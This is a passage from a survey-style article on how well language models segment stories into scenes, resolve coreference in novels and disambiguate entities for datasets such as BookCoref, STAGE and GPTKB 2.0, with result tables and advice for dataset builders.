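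The consensus leaves out boundaries that only a few people marked, so the average listener marked more boundaries than the consensus in every story. GPT-3 did too, but that alone doesn't show over-segmentation. GPT-3 marked fewer boundaries than the average listener in two of the stories. In the third, it marked more than any of the ten listeners, whose counts ranged from 15 to 133.

The paper's main finding was that GPT-3 came closer to the consensus than the average person did. On the first hearing of "Pieman", GPT-3 differed from the consensus at 26% of sentence ends and the average listener at 28%. Like raw agreement, this measure is weak when boundaries are rare. The published figures imply that the story has about 94 sentence ends, so an annotator who marked no boundaries would have differed from the consensus at only about 20%, less than either GPT-3 or the average listener.

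The number of matches is more informative. The same figures imply that about nine of GPT-3's 23 boundaries matched consensus boundaries, while 23 random ones would have matched four or five. GPT-3 had therefore learned something about how people divide stories, but it missed about half of the boundaries that listeners agreed on.

GPT-4 did better. Panela and colleagues gave it nearly the same prompt, asking for "large events", and compared it with their 20 readers of a memoir. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, GPT-4 did not mark significantly more or fewer boundaries than people did, and at 1 it marked more. LLaMA 3 marked more than people at every temperature.

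At the two lower temperatures, readers' boundaries generally agreed better with GPT-4's than with other readers'. Both models tended to find the boundaries that many people had marked, and an annotator who marks only the obvious boundaries will agree fairly well with most people. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 understood the story better than the readers did, but it is useful to a dataset builder who wants one typical division of a story.

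Panela and colleagues also showed 11 new readers the text with lines marking GPT-4's boundaries and, as a control, lines near the middle of its events. The readers judged whether each line was a real boundary and how confident they were, which gave each line a score from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). GPT-4's boundaries scored well above 0, but the control lines averaged almost exactly 0, so the readers as a group did not reject them. People apparently accept many boundaries that they would not have marked themselves.

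### Novels and comics are harder

The memoir passages were short, and the readers decided for themselves what an event was. Finding scenes in whole novels under detailed guidelines has been much harder. In 2021, researchers organised a shared task on the German novels, in which competing teams trained programs on the same data. *Scene Segmenter for the Shared Task on Scene Segmentation*, a later program trained on that data, has an F1 of 40% on dime novels and 35% on literary ones.

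In 2025, Zehe and colleagues tested newer models on nine texts. For each sentence, a model was given up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of surrounding text and answered whether the marked sentence began a new scene. They counted a boundary as correct if it was within three sentences of a gold one, which is more lenient than ordinary F1.

| Model | Method | F1, within three sentences |
|---|---|---|
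| Llama 3 8B | Prompt only | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompt only | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | Prompt only | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Prompt only | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | Trained to answer first, then give a reason | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | Trained to check action, place, time and characters, then answer | 0.62 |
| GBERT-Large | Trained on the same novels | 0.68 |

GBERT-Large is a much smaller and older kind of language model than GPT-4o, but training on annotated novels put it well ahead. The order of the steps made an even bigger difference to Llama 3 8B, whose score rose from 0.09 to 0.62 when it had to go through the four criteria before deciding.

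The prompted models were at a disadvantage because they classified each sentence separately. They had no information about which other sentences they had marked or how fast the novel usually moves, so they couldn't determine whether a jump of one day was large for that story. All of these models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now, though the kinds of mistakes are still worth knowing.

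Showing the model more text did not solve the problem. In late 2024, Guhr and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models the full guidelines with a whole novel or its chapters, and none produced satisfactory scenes. GPT-4o often split a single conversation into several scenes, probably because the speaker changed. In a brief trial in February 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model marked fewer boundaries than the human annotators did, and they had also marked every boundary it chose. The researchers did not score either trial systematically, but the contrast suggests that language models do not always split scenes too often.

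An early 2025 version of Gemini did hardly better than chance at dividing comics into scenes. Paval and colleagues report an average Pk of 0.42 against their own labels, and a second pass by the same model improved this only to 0.39. Ten runs of the first pass differed from one another by only 0.06. Gemini was dividing the comics consistently, but not as the researchers did, so running it more often would not have revealed the problem.

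### Headings, chunks and definitions

A model's score also depends on how the builder prepares the text, because some boundaries are already marked. A screenplay usually has a heading for each scene, so simple rules can find most of the divisions. STAGE, a screenplay benchmark, combines such rules with corrections by a model. Novels have chapter headings and sometimes a row of asterisks between scenes. If these markers stay in the text, a high score may only show that the model can recognise them.

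Researchers who want to test understanding remove the visible markers of a boundary. *Chapter Captor* (2020) removed headings and extra white space from 9,126 novels before testing whether programs could find the chapter breaks. Guhr and colleagues removed asterisks and chapter headings before training their program, and Panela and colleagues printed their passages without paragraph breaks. A dataset builder who only wants good labels should instead keep every clue and report the score separately for boundaries with and without a visible marker.

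A model can miss boundaries even when the text visibly marks them. Yeh and colleagues asked a model to list the chapter markers in a novel, and it often missed chapters or got the punctuation wrong, so they split the chapters with human help. This was the only step in their process that needed it.

Long texts create another difficulty because dataset builders often cut them into chunks before giving them to a model. If the model divides each chunk separately, the end of a chunk becomes the end of a scene, even in the middle of a conversation. Michelmann and colleagues avoided this with GPT-3 by starting each new chunk at the beginning of the last event in the previous one, so that the new chunk included the event and its continuation.

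Programs can also miss real boundaries at the edges of chunks, because a program given only the text after a possible boundary can't detect what has changed. Zehe and colleagues found that their trained programs missed many there. They made each chunk overlap the next by half and, for each sentence, used the chunk with the most balanced context before and after it. This removed the errors at the edges and raised GBERT-Large's score from 0.60 to 0.68.

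*Storyline Trees* (2026), a method for organising the plots of novels, has a model divide each chapter into scenes with one standard prompt. But some novels end a chapter on a cliffhanger and continue the same scene in the next, which Guhr and colleagues give as a reason not to treat chapter breaks as scene boundaries. A dataset builder who works chapter by chapter therefore needs a second check on whether the last scene of one chapter and the first scene of the next are one scene.

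Scene length depends largely on the wording of the prompt. Adding the word "long" reduced the number of events GPT-3 identified in "Tunnel Under the World" from 139 to 76, close to the average listener's 73. *LitSeg* (2026), which prepares literary texts for search, asks a model for "fine-grained plot segmentation" but also aims for pieces that readers can understand on their own. These aims conflict somewhat, since a shorter piece is more likely to depend on what came before it.

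A clear definition of a scene helps, but models don't follow it completely. Yeh and colleagues at first got different scene divisions from one run to the next. The divisions became more consistent when they told the model to start a new scene at a change of location and to explain each new scene. They then sorted 3,796 of the model's divisions in 36 works by the explanation given for each.

| Reason in the model's explanation | Share of divisions |
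|---|---|
| Change of location | 72.7% |
| Characters enter or leave | 10.6% |
| Focus shifts, for example to a new topic of conversation | 10.5% |
| A character's action | 3.9% |
| Change of time | 2.2% |

The model therefore gave a reason other than the one in the prompt for about 1,000 boundaries, more than a quarter of the total. The figures describe the model's explanations, which may not be what led it to start a new scene. They also don't show how many changes of location it missed, because the researchers looked only at the boundaries it had made.

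### Too many scenes, or shorter ones?

When a model marks more boundaries than the gold labels, it may be wrong, or it may be dividing the story more finely in a way that a careful reader could defend. If it is dividing the story more finely, it should still mark nearly all of the gold boundaries, and its extra boundaries should fall at real but smaller changes. If it is guessing, it will also miss gold boundaries.

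By this test, a preference for shorter events does not fully explain GPT-3's results. It marked more boundaries in "Pieman" than the consensus contains, but still missed about half of the consensus boundaries. Some of those may have been near misses, because listeners press the button after a delay and the researchers moved each press to the nearest sentence end.

Llama 3 8B, when only prompted, marked almost every sentence because the plot had advanced slightly. Nobody would call that a division into scenes.

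The program that Zehe and colleagues trained in 2021 is a less clear case. It marked about four times as many scenes as the annotators did, and almost every extra boundary fit one of the reasons listed in the guidelines. But it was given only two sentences on either side of each possible boundary, so it could not judge how important a change was. It also made plain errors, such as marking a boundary where characters only talked about a place, or where a metaphor described a couple who needed "a narrow bridge" to get back together.

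The best program from 2025 comes much closer to a defensible alternative to the annotators' scene divisions. In one *Harry Potter* chapter, it found every gold boundary and added three. One of the added boundaries falls where a young woman walks into a bedroom with a breakfast tray. The annotators treated this as an interruption, but under Labatut's rule it would be a new scene. The researchers read 39 of the program's false boundaries and judged 25 to be possible scene changes and 14 clearly wrong.

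That is probably too generous, because the researchers knew that a program had proposed each boundary and were looking for its reason. Readers in the study by Panela and colleagues did not reject even lines in the middle of events. A fairer test would mix the model's extra boundaries with random sentence ends and with boundaries that only one human annotator had marked, without telling the judges where each came from. If they accept the model's boundaries about as often as the single annotator's, the model's finer division is as defensible as a person's.

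The 2025 program also missed real boundaries, and did so more often than it marked false ones. Across all the test texts, its precision was 78% and its recall was 62%. The researchers examined 20 missed boundaries and judged 12 of them to be definite errors. In many of the misses, the program had joined a short summary passage to the scene next to it.

Weaker models split scenes too often. With stronger models, much of the disagreement seems to be about how large a change must be to start a new scene, and people disagree about that too. Dataset builders can reduce this disagreement by including several borderline examples in the prompt, such as a new arrival, a telephone call or a walk to the next room, with the decision for each. They should then compare the model's scene count with those of several human annotators, since a single annotator may prefer unusually long or short scenes.

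### What a wrong boundary does to later labels

Scene boundaries usually come first, and other labels depend on them. Yeh and colleagues' model gives each scene a location and a list of characters. Huang and colleagues' annotators tagged places and actions in film clips cut at scene boundaries. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a process that assigns each scene one main viewpoint, a set of narrative scores and a summary.

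If a model misses the boundary before "An hour later", the passage about Anna becomes one scene with one list of characters. A dataset that uses this list as a record of who was present will falsely place Anna with Smith on the quay. If each scene can have only one location, the dataset will also omit either the kitchen or the quay.

Missed scene boundaries can add many false relationships to a map of characters. Suppose a dataset builder links every pair of characters who appear in the same scene. If one scene has four characters and the next has five others, there are 6 + 10 = 16 links. Merging the scenes gives 36 links, and the 20 extra links join characters who may never have met.

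A false boundary removes information instead. If a model starts a new scene at the telephone call, Anna may be missing from the second scene because the text doesn't mention her again, even though she is still sitting in the kitchen. The answer key would then be wrong for a question about who could have overheard the call.

Scene boundaries also affect how hard a benchmark appears to be. Some questions are meant to test whether a model can combine evidence from different parts of a story, and a builder may identify them by checking that their evidence comes from two scenes. If there is a false boundary in the middle of a conversation, a question can pass this check even when its evidence is in two neighbouring sentences. Counting the sentences between the two pieces of evidence would catch most of these errors. A missed boundary may cause the builder to leave out a question that does need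 two scenes.

Builders can make these mistakes easier to repair by storing each label's position in the text as well as its scene number. If someone later moves a boundary, a program can then reassign the labels attached to particular sentences, and only the summaries and other whole-scene labels need to be redone. *Storyline Trees* has the model return the last sentence of each scene so that a program can find the boundary in the original text. A program should check that the sentence occurs there exactly once. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, about 15% of the quotations that a model extracted from novels and other works that were not plays did not match the text.

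## Can a model tell which mentions refer to the same character or thing?

Once a story is divided into scenes, a dataset builder usually wants to know who is in each one. Searching for names misses the many references to a character that are pronouns or descriptions. In the passage about Anna and the Smiths, only one of the three mentions of Anna uses her name.

Annotating coreference in a long text is slow because the annotator has to keep track of everyone who has appeared so far. Dataset builders have therefore mostly used short texts. LitBank, a standard collection of English fiction, covers only about the first 2,000 words of each of its 100 books. A good score on such excerpts doesn't show that a model can connect a character in chapter 2 with the same character in chapter 40.

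### How BookCoref labels a whole novel

In *BookCoref*, Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues (2025) combined several programs to label the characters in 50 complete books, which average more than 200,000 tokens. They began with a list of each book's characters, taken from the database Wikidata and online study guides.

The list makes the task much easier because the annotator only has to choose a name for each mention, much as with ordinary class labels. But a character missing from the list gets no cluster.

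The process has four steps:

1. A program trained on LitBank finds names and descriptions, such as "Miss Bingley" or "her brother", and links each to a character on the list. It ignores pronouns.
2. Qwen2 7B, a small language model, receives each linked mention with 400 words of surrounding text and answers yes or no to whether the mention refers to that character. If it answers no, the program deletes the link.
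3. Maverick, a specialised coreference program, reads the book in windows of up to 1,500 words. It adds pronouns and other missing mentions to the clusters that already have a mention in that window. Each cluster carries a character's name, so joining the clusters from different windows requires no further decision.
4. If a window never names a character, Maverick has nothing to add to. A version for longer texts therefore goes through the book again in groups of ten windows. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, this step correctly attached "his sister" to Georgiana Darcy.

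Martinelli and colleagues wanted the links to be as precise as possible before the third step, because Maverick can recover a missing link but may extend a wrong one to other mentions. In one scene, Elizabeth tells her sister Jane that Miss Bingley has noticed her brother's love for Jane and wants him to marry Miss Darcy. The first step linked "her brother" to Mr Darcy, although he is Charles Bingley. Without the filter, Maverick also attached "him" to Mr Darcy, which would mean that Miss Bingley wanted Mr Darcy to marry his own sister. With the filter, the wrong link was removed, and Maverick attached both mentions to Bingley. In another passage, the filter deleted correct links to Mr Darcy and Lady Catherine, and Maverick restored both.

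The table gives average results on three books with gold labels. Precision and recall here refer to the links between mentions and characters.

| Steps used | Precision | Recall | CoNLL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking only | 88.6% | 30.9% | 34.2 |
| Linking and filter | 93.8% | 29.8% | 33.9 |
| Linking and both expansions, no filter | 78.7% | 87.8% | 74.7 |
| Linking, filter and first expansion | 90.3% | 80.4% | 77.7 |
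| All four steps | 83.2% | 89.8% | 80.5 |

These figures imply that the filter deleted roughly half of the wrong links and about 4% of the correct ones. A builder who scored the labels straight after the filter might have dropped it, because it slightly lowered the CoNLL score. But it raised the score of the finished labels by almost six points. It even improved the final recall, since a pronoun wrongly attached to Darcy is also missing from Bingley's cluster. A builder should therefore judge each step by its effect on the finished labels.

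The filter's task was fairly easy. It included no pronouns, and over 40% of the mentions matched a character's name exactly. Martinelli and colleagues also suggest that Qwen2 sometimes answered from memory instead of the text, which is quite likely with a novel as famous as *Pride and Prejudice*. The filter might do worse on an obscure or new book, though a stronger model would probably make up some of the difference.

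### How good are the silver labels?

Other researchers had already annotated one of the three gold books, *Animal Farm*. Three of the study's own researchers annotated the other two, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, in about 120 hours. At that pace, the other 50 books would have taken more than 6,500 hours.

Martinelli and colleagues use MUC, a link-based measure, to compare the finished labels with human work. The automatic labels score 93.3 against the gold labels, and the human annotators scored 96.1 against one another. The comparison is much less impressive than the closeness of these scores suggests.

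One reason is that MUC barely penalises falsely merging large clusters. BookNLP, a widely used program for analysing fiction, scored 83.1 on MUC for the same three books, but only 2.4 on CEAF-e, which compares whole clusters. The other is that the human figure comes from a sample of 2,000 words, about 1% of what the three annotators labelled. The automatic labels had to be consistent over entire novels, where two mentions of the same character are on average about 35,000 tokens apart.

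A precision of 83.2% means that about one in six of the final links does not match the gold labels. Most of these errors come from the expansion steps, and the last step alone lowered precision by seven points while raising recall by nine.

Labels of this quality are still very useful for training. Longdoc, a program designed for long documents, scored 46.6 on the three gold books before training on the silver labels and 67.0 afterwards. The silver labels would be a poor standard for judging a program's answers, and Martinelli and colleagues use only the gold books for testing.

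### Does agreement between models identify the easy cases?

A dataset builder can accept an answer when several models agree on it and have people judge only the cases where the models disagree. This saves work, but it is safe only if people also find the cases where the models agree clear.

In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD*, Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues (2026) selected 1,024 Czech passages, each with one highlighted expression, and asked three annotators to find its antecedent, the earlier expression that it refers back to. The annotators were native speakers, mostly language students, and had to explain every choice. The researchers had already run five coreference models on the passages. All five agreed in 352 cases, and at least two disagreed in the other 672.

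| Cases | All three people agreed | At least two agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 83% |
| Models agreed | 66% | 91% |
| Models disagreed | 39% | 79% |
| Highlighted word was "it" | 38% | 75% |

Agreement between models is a real but weak sign that a case is easy. Even when all five models agreed, at least one person gave a different answer in about a third of cases. When the models disagreed, all three people still agreed in 39% of cases.

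The five models were also not independent, because they all came from CorPipe, a specialised coreference system, and the researchers had trained them on the same collection. Nedoluzhko and colleagues attribute part of the models' agreement to chance and to biases from the training data. The published table covers only agreement among people, so it doesn't show how often people preferred the models' shared answer.

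The researchers chose passages with at least two grammatically possible antecedents and included twice as many cases where the models disagreed, so the 49% is not an estimate for ordinary text. They also counted two annotators as disagreeing whenever the two copied different words, even if both had chosen earlier mentions of the same thing.

Other disagreements are about meaning. In a car review, one annotator linked "the vehicle itself" to an earlier mention of the car model in general, and another linked it to the particular car the journalist had tested. Both readings make sense, and the choice affects whether a statement about the test car becomes a statement about every car of that model.

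But disagreement alone doesn't prove that a text is ambiguous. Nedoluzhko and colleagues cite a 2019 study of about 108,000 English expressions with an average of 20 judgments each. Experts who examined a sample found real ambiguity in only about 9% of the expressions. They attributed the other disagreements to mistakes, the annotation scheme and the software.

Dataset builders can reasonably use disagreement between models to decide which cases people should check first. But people should also check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, because otherwise they would miss mistakes the models share.

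### A check on three documents

Some projects test their model's coreference labels on very little text. In *What's the Point?*, Ranum, Hadfield and Bowden (2026) wanted to train a program to follow pointing in sign language, where a signer can point to a place in the air to refer to somebody mentioned earlier. They had a language model group the mentions in English translations of signed conversations, from two collections totalling 727 documents. To choose a model, they annotated three documents themselves.

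| Accuracy on | gpt-oss:20b | gpt-oss:120b | ChatGPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First document | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Second document | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Third document | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Ranum and colleagues used gpt-oss:120b, whose accuracy averaged 0.85 across three documents. With so few documents, a standard 95% interval around that average runs from about 0.64 to above 1, the highest possible accuracy. They call the check a coarse estimate. It may be enough to rule out a very bad model, but it can't show whether the labels as a whole are closer to 70% or 95% correct.

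Adding 30 more documents would have taken only two and a half hours, at about five minutes each. A second annotator would have shown how well people agree on the same task.

Even a larger check of this sort would have missed some errors, because the model labelled the translations without seeing the video. If a signer points to one of two women and the translation has only "she", the text may not show which woman is meant. Ranum and colleagues also tested their linking program partly against the language model's labels, so a high score on those labels could mean that the program had learned the model's mistakes.

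### Language models against specialised systems

Novák and colleagues report that a specialised system still won the 2026 shared task, a much broader comparison, but that language models had almost caught up.

| System | Method | CoNLL score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble | Seven copies of a specialised model | 77.1 |
| LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 27B, trained for coreference | 74.3 |
| UWB | Mainly Gemma 3 27B, trained for coreference | 73.8 |
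| PortNLP | Qwen 3 14B, trained for coreference | 68.7 |
| Baseline | An older specialised program | 54.5 |
| Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5 with instructions and examples | 46.2 |

The best language model scored less than three points below the winner, compared with 13 points the year before. On the English novels in LitBank, it scored about the same as the winner (85.4 against 85.3).

Two of these systems, LatticeNLP and UWB, marked only the main word of each mention, such as "sister" in "his younger sister". This is enough for the competition's main score. When scoring required the whole phrase, LatticeNLP dropped to 41.8, while CorPipeEnsemble still scored 74.1. A dataset builder who wants complete phrases from LatticeNLP or UWB would need another step to find them.

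Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly without special training, but this is limited evidence that language models can't do the task. Many of the datasets include pronouns that speakers leave out, as Spanish speakers often do, and Landcore was not designed to label them. In the three English datasets, which have few such pronouns, Haiku scored only three to seven points below the baseline. It was also a small model from 2025, and the best current models are far more capable.

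Training probably helps partly because it teaches a model the conventions of each dataset. Some datasets label only people and places, while others label almost any noun phrase. LatticeNLP's developers trained their model further on each dataset for this reason. A general model may be good at matching mentions in a story and still lose points for marking some that the guidelines exclude.

*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which general-purpose models often did worse than specialised systems. A dataset builder with enough gold labels can train a language model, though *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026) notes that training and running a large one still takes a lot of computing power. A small project may need less computing power if it uses a specialised program and then a language model as a filter, as BookCoref does.

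### Altered text

Language models often do coreference by copying out the text and adding a label to each mention, and the copy may contain mistakes. In *Literary Coreference Annotation with LLMs*, Hicke and Mimno (2024) trained several older models to copy and label sentences from novels. The smallest version of T5 changed "Mr." to "Mrs." five times, replaced the word "their" 82 times, and turned "Katharine" into "Catarine".

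These errors are particularly harmful here because names, titles and pronouns are the main evidence for who is who. The largest T5 model made far fewer, averaging 0.1 edits per sentence. Current models are much larger and probably copy better, but even rare errors add up over the thousands of sentences in a novel, so a dataset builder should check every copy automatically.

The organisers of the shared task supplied a program that moves the model's labels onto the original text. It first repairs missing brackets around mentions and lines up the model's copy with the original word by word. The dataset therefore keeps the author's words even if the model changed some.

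Asking the model only for labels is safer than asking it for a labeled copy of the text. Ranum and colleagues' program gave the model a numbered conversation with a list of mentions for each turn, and the model returned only cluster numbers. If it returned too many or too few, the program tried again up to three times and then cut the passage in half. This method prevents the model from altering the text, but counting the labels can't detect two in the wrong order.

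### Lost long-range links

Long texts cause errors even when a model handles each part well. Ranum and colleagues' program divided conversations into chunks of 100 turns and assigned new cluster numbers in each chunk. A brother mentioned in turns 90 and 110 would therefore be treated as two people at first. Later rules rejoined some of these clusters, mainly those for people the signers had pointed to.

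In BookCoref, Martinelli and colleagues scored programs' labels across whole books, then scored the same labels separately within short windows. For Dual cache, a program for long documents, the CoNLL score rose from 52.5 to 75.2. The program grouped most mentions correctly within a few pages but often failed to connect those groups across the book. Some of the difference may come from the measures, which tend to give lower scores on whole books.

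In the shared task, LatticeNLP and UWB had similar overall scores and mostly used the same base model, but on long French novels LatticeNLP scored 80.2 and UWB scored 60.5. UWB moved a large overlapping window through the novels, while LatticeNLP labelled six sentences at a time and passed earlier results on to the next step. Their training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that a model that can accept a long input won't necessarily keep track of the characters in it.

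Over long distances, systems can wrongly merge different entities or split one entity into several. Novák and colleagues measured the distance between each entity's first and last mentions. In the gold labels for the French novels, this distance was at most 4,435 words for 95% of entities. In UWB's output it was 9,370 words, which suggests that UWB merged different entities from distant parts of a book. Most of the other systems produced much shorter distances than the gold labels, a likely sign of false splits.

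### Groups and vague pronouns

Sometimes neither merging nor splitting gives a correct answer. Suppose Anna and Smith walk to the harbour, and "they" look for the boat. The pronoun doesn't belong in Anna's cluster or in Smith's. Putting it in both would imply that Anna and Smith are the same person, because all the mentions in a cluster refer to one entity. A separate cluster for "they" avoids this error but loses the information about who "they" are. The best solution is to create a cluster for the pair and record Anna and Smith as its members.

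Most coreference datasets leave out mentions that refer back to two or more separate mentions. Martinelli and colleagues, for example, told their annotators not to label them. This keeps the clusters simple, but anyone who uses them to list what a character did will miss things the character did with somebody else.

With other pronouns, it is unclear who the members are. If Anna telephones the harbour office and "they" haven't seen the boat, "they" could be the office, its staff or the one man who answered. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares models with trained annotators on whether "they" is singular or plural, separates the antecedent from the referent, the actual person or group. A pronoun can have a referent even if no earlier words mention it. In that case, an annotator who must always choose an earlier mention will have to invent a link.

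A model may identify a pronoun as ambiguous and still choose a single referent for it. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, used sentences in which an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and then sends "it" somewhere. "It" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. When the researchers asked two models directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both answered yes every time. But when asked to choose a referent from a list, the models almost never chose "any of the above".

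The train was a particular problem because the sentence never mentions it. The models rarely included the train when asked to list every possible referent, but when asked whether "it" could be the train, they answered yes in about 60% of cases. One model answered yes almost as often when the engineer had detached the engine and there was no longer a train, so the question had probably suggested the answer.

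Both models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. Larger models may well be more consistent. But the wording would matter for human annotators too, since they can't record two answers on a form that allows only one.

Guidelines can settle some of these cases by specifying whose point of view to use. In a fairy tale, the characters may not know that a beggar is the king in disguise. FantasyCoref, one of the datasets in the shared task, uses the viewpoint of an author who knows the whole story, so mentions of the beggar and the king would share a cluster from the start. A dataset about what each character knows would have to keep those mentions in separate clusters until that character learns who the beggar is.

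For the cases that remain, annotators and models need other options besides a cluster number. Nedoluzhko and colleagues' annotators could enter one mark for "no antecedent" and another when they were completely undecided. Ranum and colleagues' prompt told the model to return a dash both when a phrase did not refer to an entity and when the model was unsure, so the labels don't show how many dashes were difficult cases that a person should have read.

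## Can a model separate entities that share a name and join names that share an entity?

Coreference systems follow a text from sentence to sentence, but disambiguation across a long work or a collection usually starts from short records made from separate passages. One record might contain the name "Smith", a description ("a man who makes tea for Anna") and the source sentence, while another, from forty pages later, might contain the name "Harbourmaster Smith". The model has to decide whether both records describe the same man, often without reading the pages in between.

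Names alone are poor evidence of whether two mentions refer to the same entity. "Munich" is both a city and a 2005 film, while "New York City" and "The Big Apple" are the same place. Two projects had language models make these merge-or-split decisions on a large scale. *STAGE* (2026) covers the characters, places and objects in 151 screenplays. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents GPTKB 2.0, which covers 1.6 million entities of every kind.

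### Candidate search

A model can't compare every record with every other one. An English screenplay in STAGE has about 346 entities on average even after merging, which form almost 60,000 pairs. The entities in GPTKB 2.0 form about 1.3 trillion pairs. A program therefore picks a few likely matches for each record, and the model judges only those.

This search limits the final result, because a model can't choose an entity that isn't on its list. In *DELICATE* (2025), a system that links names in historical Italian texts, the right entity was among the first 50 candidates for 86% of mentions in one dataset and 70% in another. Even a perfect model would have got the remaining 14% and 30% wrong.

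Adding candidates helps less as the list grows. In the easier dataset, going from one candidate to 20 raised the share from 65% to 82%, and going from 20 to 50 added only four points. *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026) warns that a model may choose less accurately from 100 candidates than from 10 carefully selected ones, because the extra options distract it.

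### How STAGE merges the records of a screenplay

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads each screenplay in pieces and lists the entities in each piece. There are seven types: characters, places, objects, organisations, points in time, concepts and "occasions", such as a ceremony. A character may have a full name in one piece and only a first name in another. STAGE joins the records in five steps:

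1. The model corrects unclear names and wrong types. If it can't do this reliably for a record, the record stays separate and takes no part in the merging.
2. A program looks for records of suitable types whose names or aliases overlap, such as "Smith" and "Harbourmaster Smith".
3. The program also searches by meaning. It turns each name and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two records is a weighted average, S = α × (similarity of names) + (1 − α) × (similarity of descriptions). The program links each record to its nearest neighbours, estimates from this network how many groups there are, and sorts the records into that many groups. Records in the same group become candidates, along with those from the second step.
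4. The model labels candidate pairs "same", "different" or "uncertain". A "same" verdict leads to a merge only if the model is confident, the types and scenes are compatible, and no earlier "different" verdict rules it out.
5. The model compares clusters that have become neighbours through these merges, using all their names, their timelines and the evidence from the screenplay. It does this at most twice, and stops after one round if that round produces no merge.

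Uncertain cases stay apart. Human reviewers later check the entities against the scenes they came from.

The candidate search is deliberately wide because an unnecessary candidate adds only one more question to the model, while the model may never consider a candidate that the search misses. Including descriptions in the search also helps when names have nothing in common. For example, "Anna" and "the doctor" can become candidates if both descriptions mention the surgery.

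### The 20-film study

To test the merging, the researchers used six films to set one threshold and 14 others to measure the results. Two people with screenwriting or directing experience independently sorted the records into clusters, and a third adjudicated their disagreements. Each record had a name, a scene number, a description and one sentence of evidence. *STAGE* reports these results for the 14 test films:

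| Records and method | False merges | False splits | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English characters: exact name matching | 0 | 84 | 100% | 51.2% |
| English characters: embeddings only | 2 | 142 | 93.8% | 17.4% |
| English characters: Maverick | 0 | 22 | 100% | 87.2% |
| English characters: STAGE | 1 | 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| All seven types, both languages: exact name matching | 8 | 118 | 94.9% | 56.0% |
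| All seven types, both languages: embeddings only | 18 | 224 | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| All seven types, both languages: STAGE | 14 | 4 | 95.0% | 98.5% |

The percentages fit the error counts only if the errors are counted in pairs of records, with 172 true pairs among the English characters and 268 in the larger test. Maverick's 22 false splits are therefore 22 missing pairs, which could all come from a single character whose 13 records were split into groups of 11 and 2.

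Maverick, the coreference program that BookCoref used, was also at a disadvantage because it normally processes continuous text, and here it had short records with one sentence of evidence each. *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (2026) lists three public versions of Maverick, trained on OntoNotes, LitBank and PreCo, none of which is a collection of screenplays. The comparison is good evidence that STAGE's process suits its own task better, but it doesn't show that language models are better at coreference in general.

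The embeddings are useful for finding candidates but did very badly when used to make the final decision. Most of STAGE's success must therefore come from the other steps, probably above all the model's verdicts.

STAGE did less well on the larger test, where it made 14 false merges, compared with 8 for exact name matching. The extra false merges were still worth accepting, because STAGE made only 4 false splits, compared with 118 for name matching. The larger test appears to include the English characters. If it does, 13 of the 14 false merges involve either the Chinese films or entities that aren't characters.

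All the methods received ready-made records with fixed mention boundaries, so STAGE's recall of 100% covers only those records. The study doesn't show how many characters or objects DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed when it first read the screenplays.

### How GPTKB 2.0 decides whether an entity is new

Hu and colleagues built GPTKB 2.0 from GPT-5.1's answers, without any source text. They asked the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the entities in its answers, and so on. Each fact is a triple with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Europe, has major city, Munich". They collected 38.4 million triples in 70 days for about $7,000.

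Whenever the object of a triple is a name, the system has to decide whether it already has that entity:

1. A program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names, again using embeddings. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, reads the new name, its triple and the candidates' descriptions. It picks a candidate, "none of the above" or "unsure".
2. If the answer is "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the apparently new entity.
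3. The program searches again, this time among entities with exactly the same name, and selects the five with the most similar descriptions. GPT-5 mini compares the descriptions and picks a candidate or "none of the above". It no longer has the option "unsure".

The triple is often enough to identify the entity a name refers to. In "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich", Munich can't be the city, because Amalric is an actor. In "Emerald City, contrasts with, The Big Apple", the model correctly identified The Big Apple as New York City.

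The second search is for very common names. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", and a search by name gives no basis for choosing which five to show the model. Hu and colleagues also built a version without this search and checked 200 of its decisions. In 22 of 100 cases where the model had merged a name into an existing entity, the collection contained further duplicates of that entity. The model had also wrongly merged 5 of 100 entities that were new. Hu and colleagues suggest that the second search could have caught these false merges, but it is hard to see how, since it receives only names that the first step classified as new.

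The order of the decisions matters too. If the system handles "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, before the collection contains the city, neither is a candidate for the other, and both become new entities. The system therefore groups similar names and starts with one from each group. It handles further triples with the same name in parallel only after that name has come up more than 50 times.

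Disambiguation makes a large difference to users of the data. When Hu and colleagues treated every distinct name as a separate entity, the collection listed 365 members of the Eurozone. After disambiguation, it listed 30. The true number is 21, and they attribute the excess to difficulty separating countries from their governments.

### How often the models were right

Before the full run, Hu and colleagues compared three models on 100 decisions. The right answer was to add a new entity in half of them and to merge the name into an existing entity in the other half.

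| Correct decisions | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
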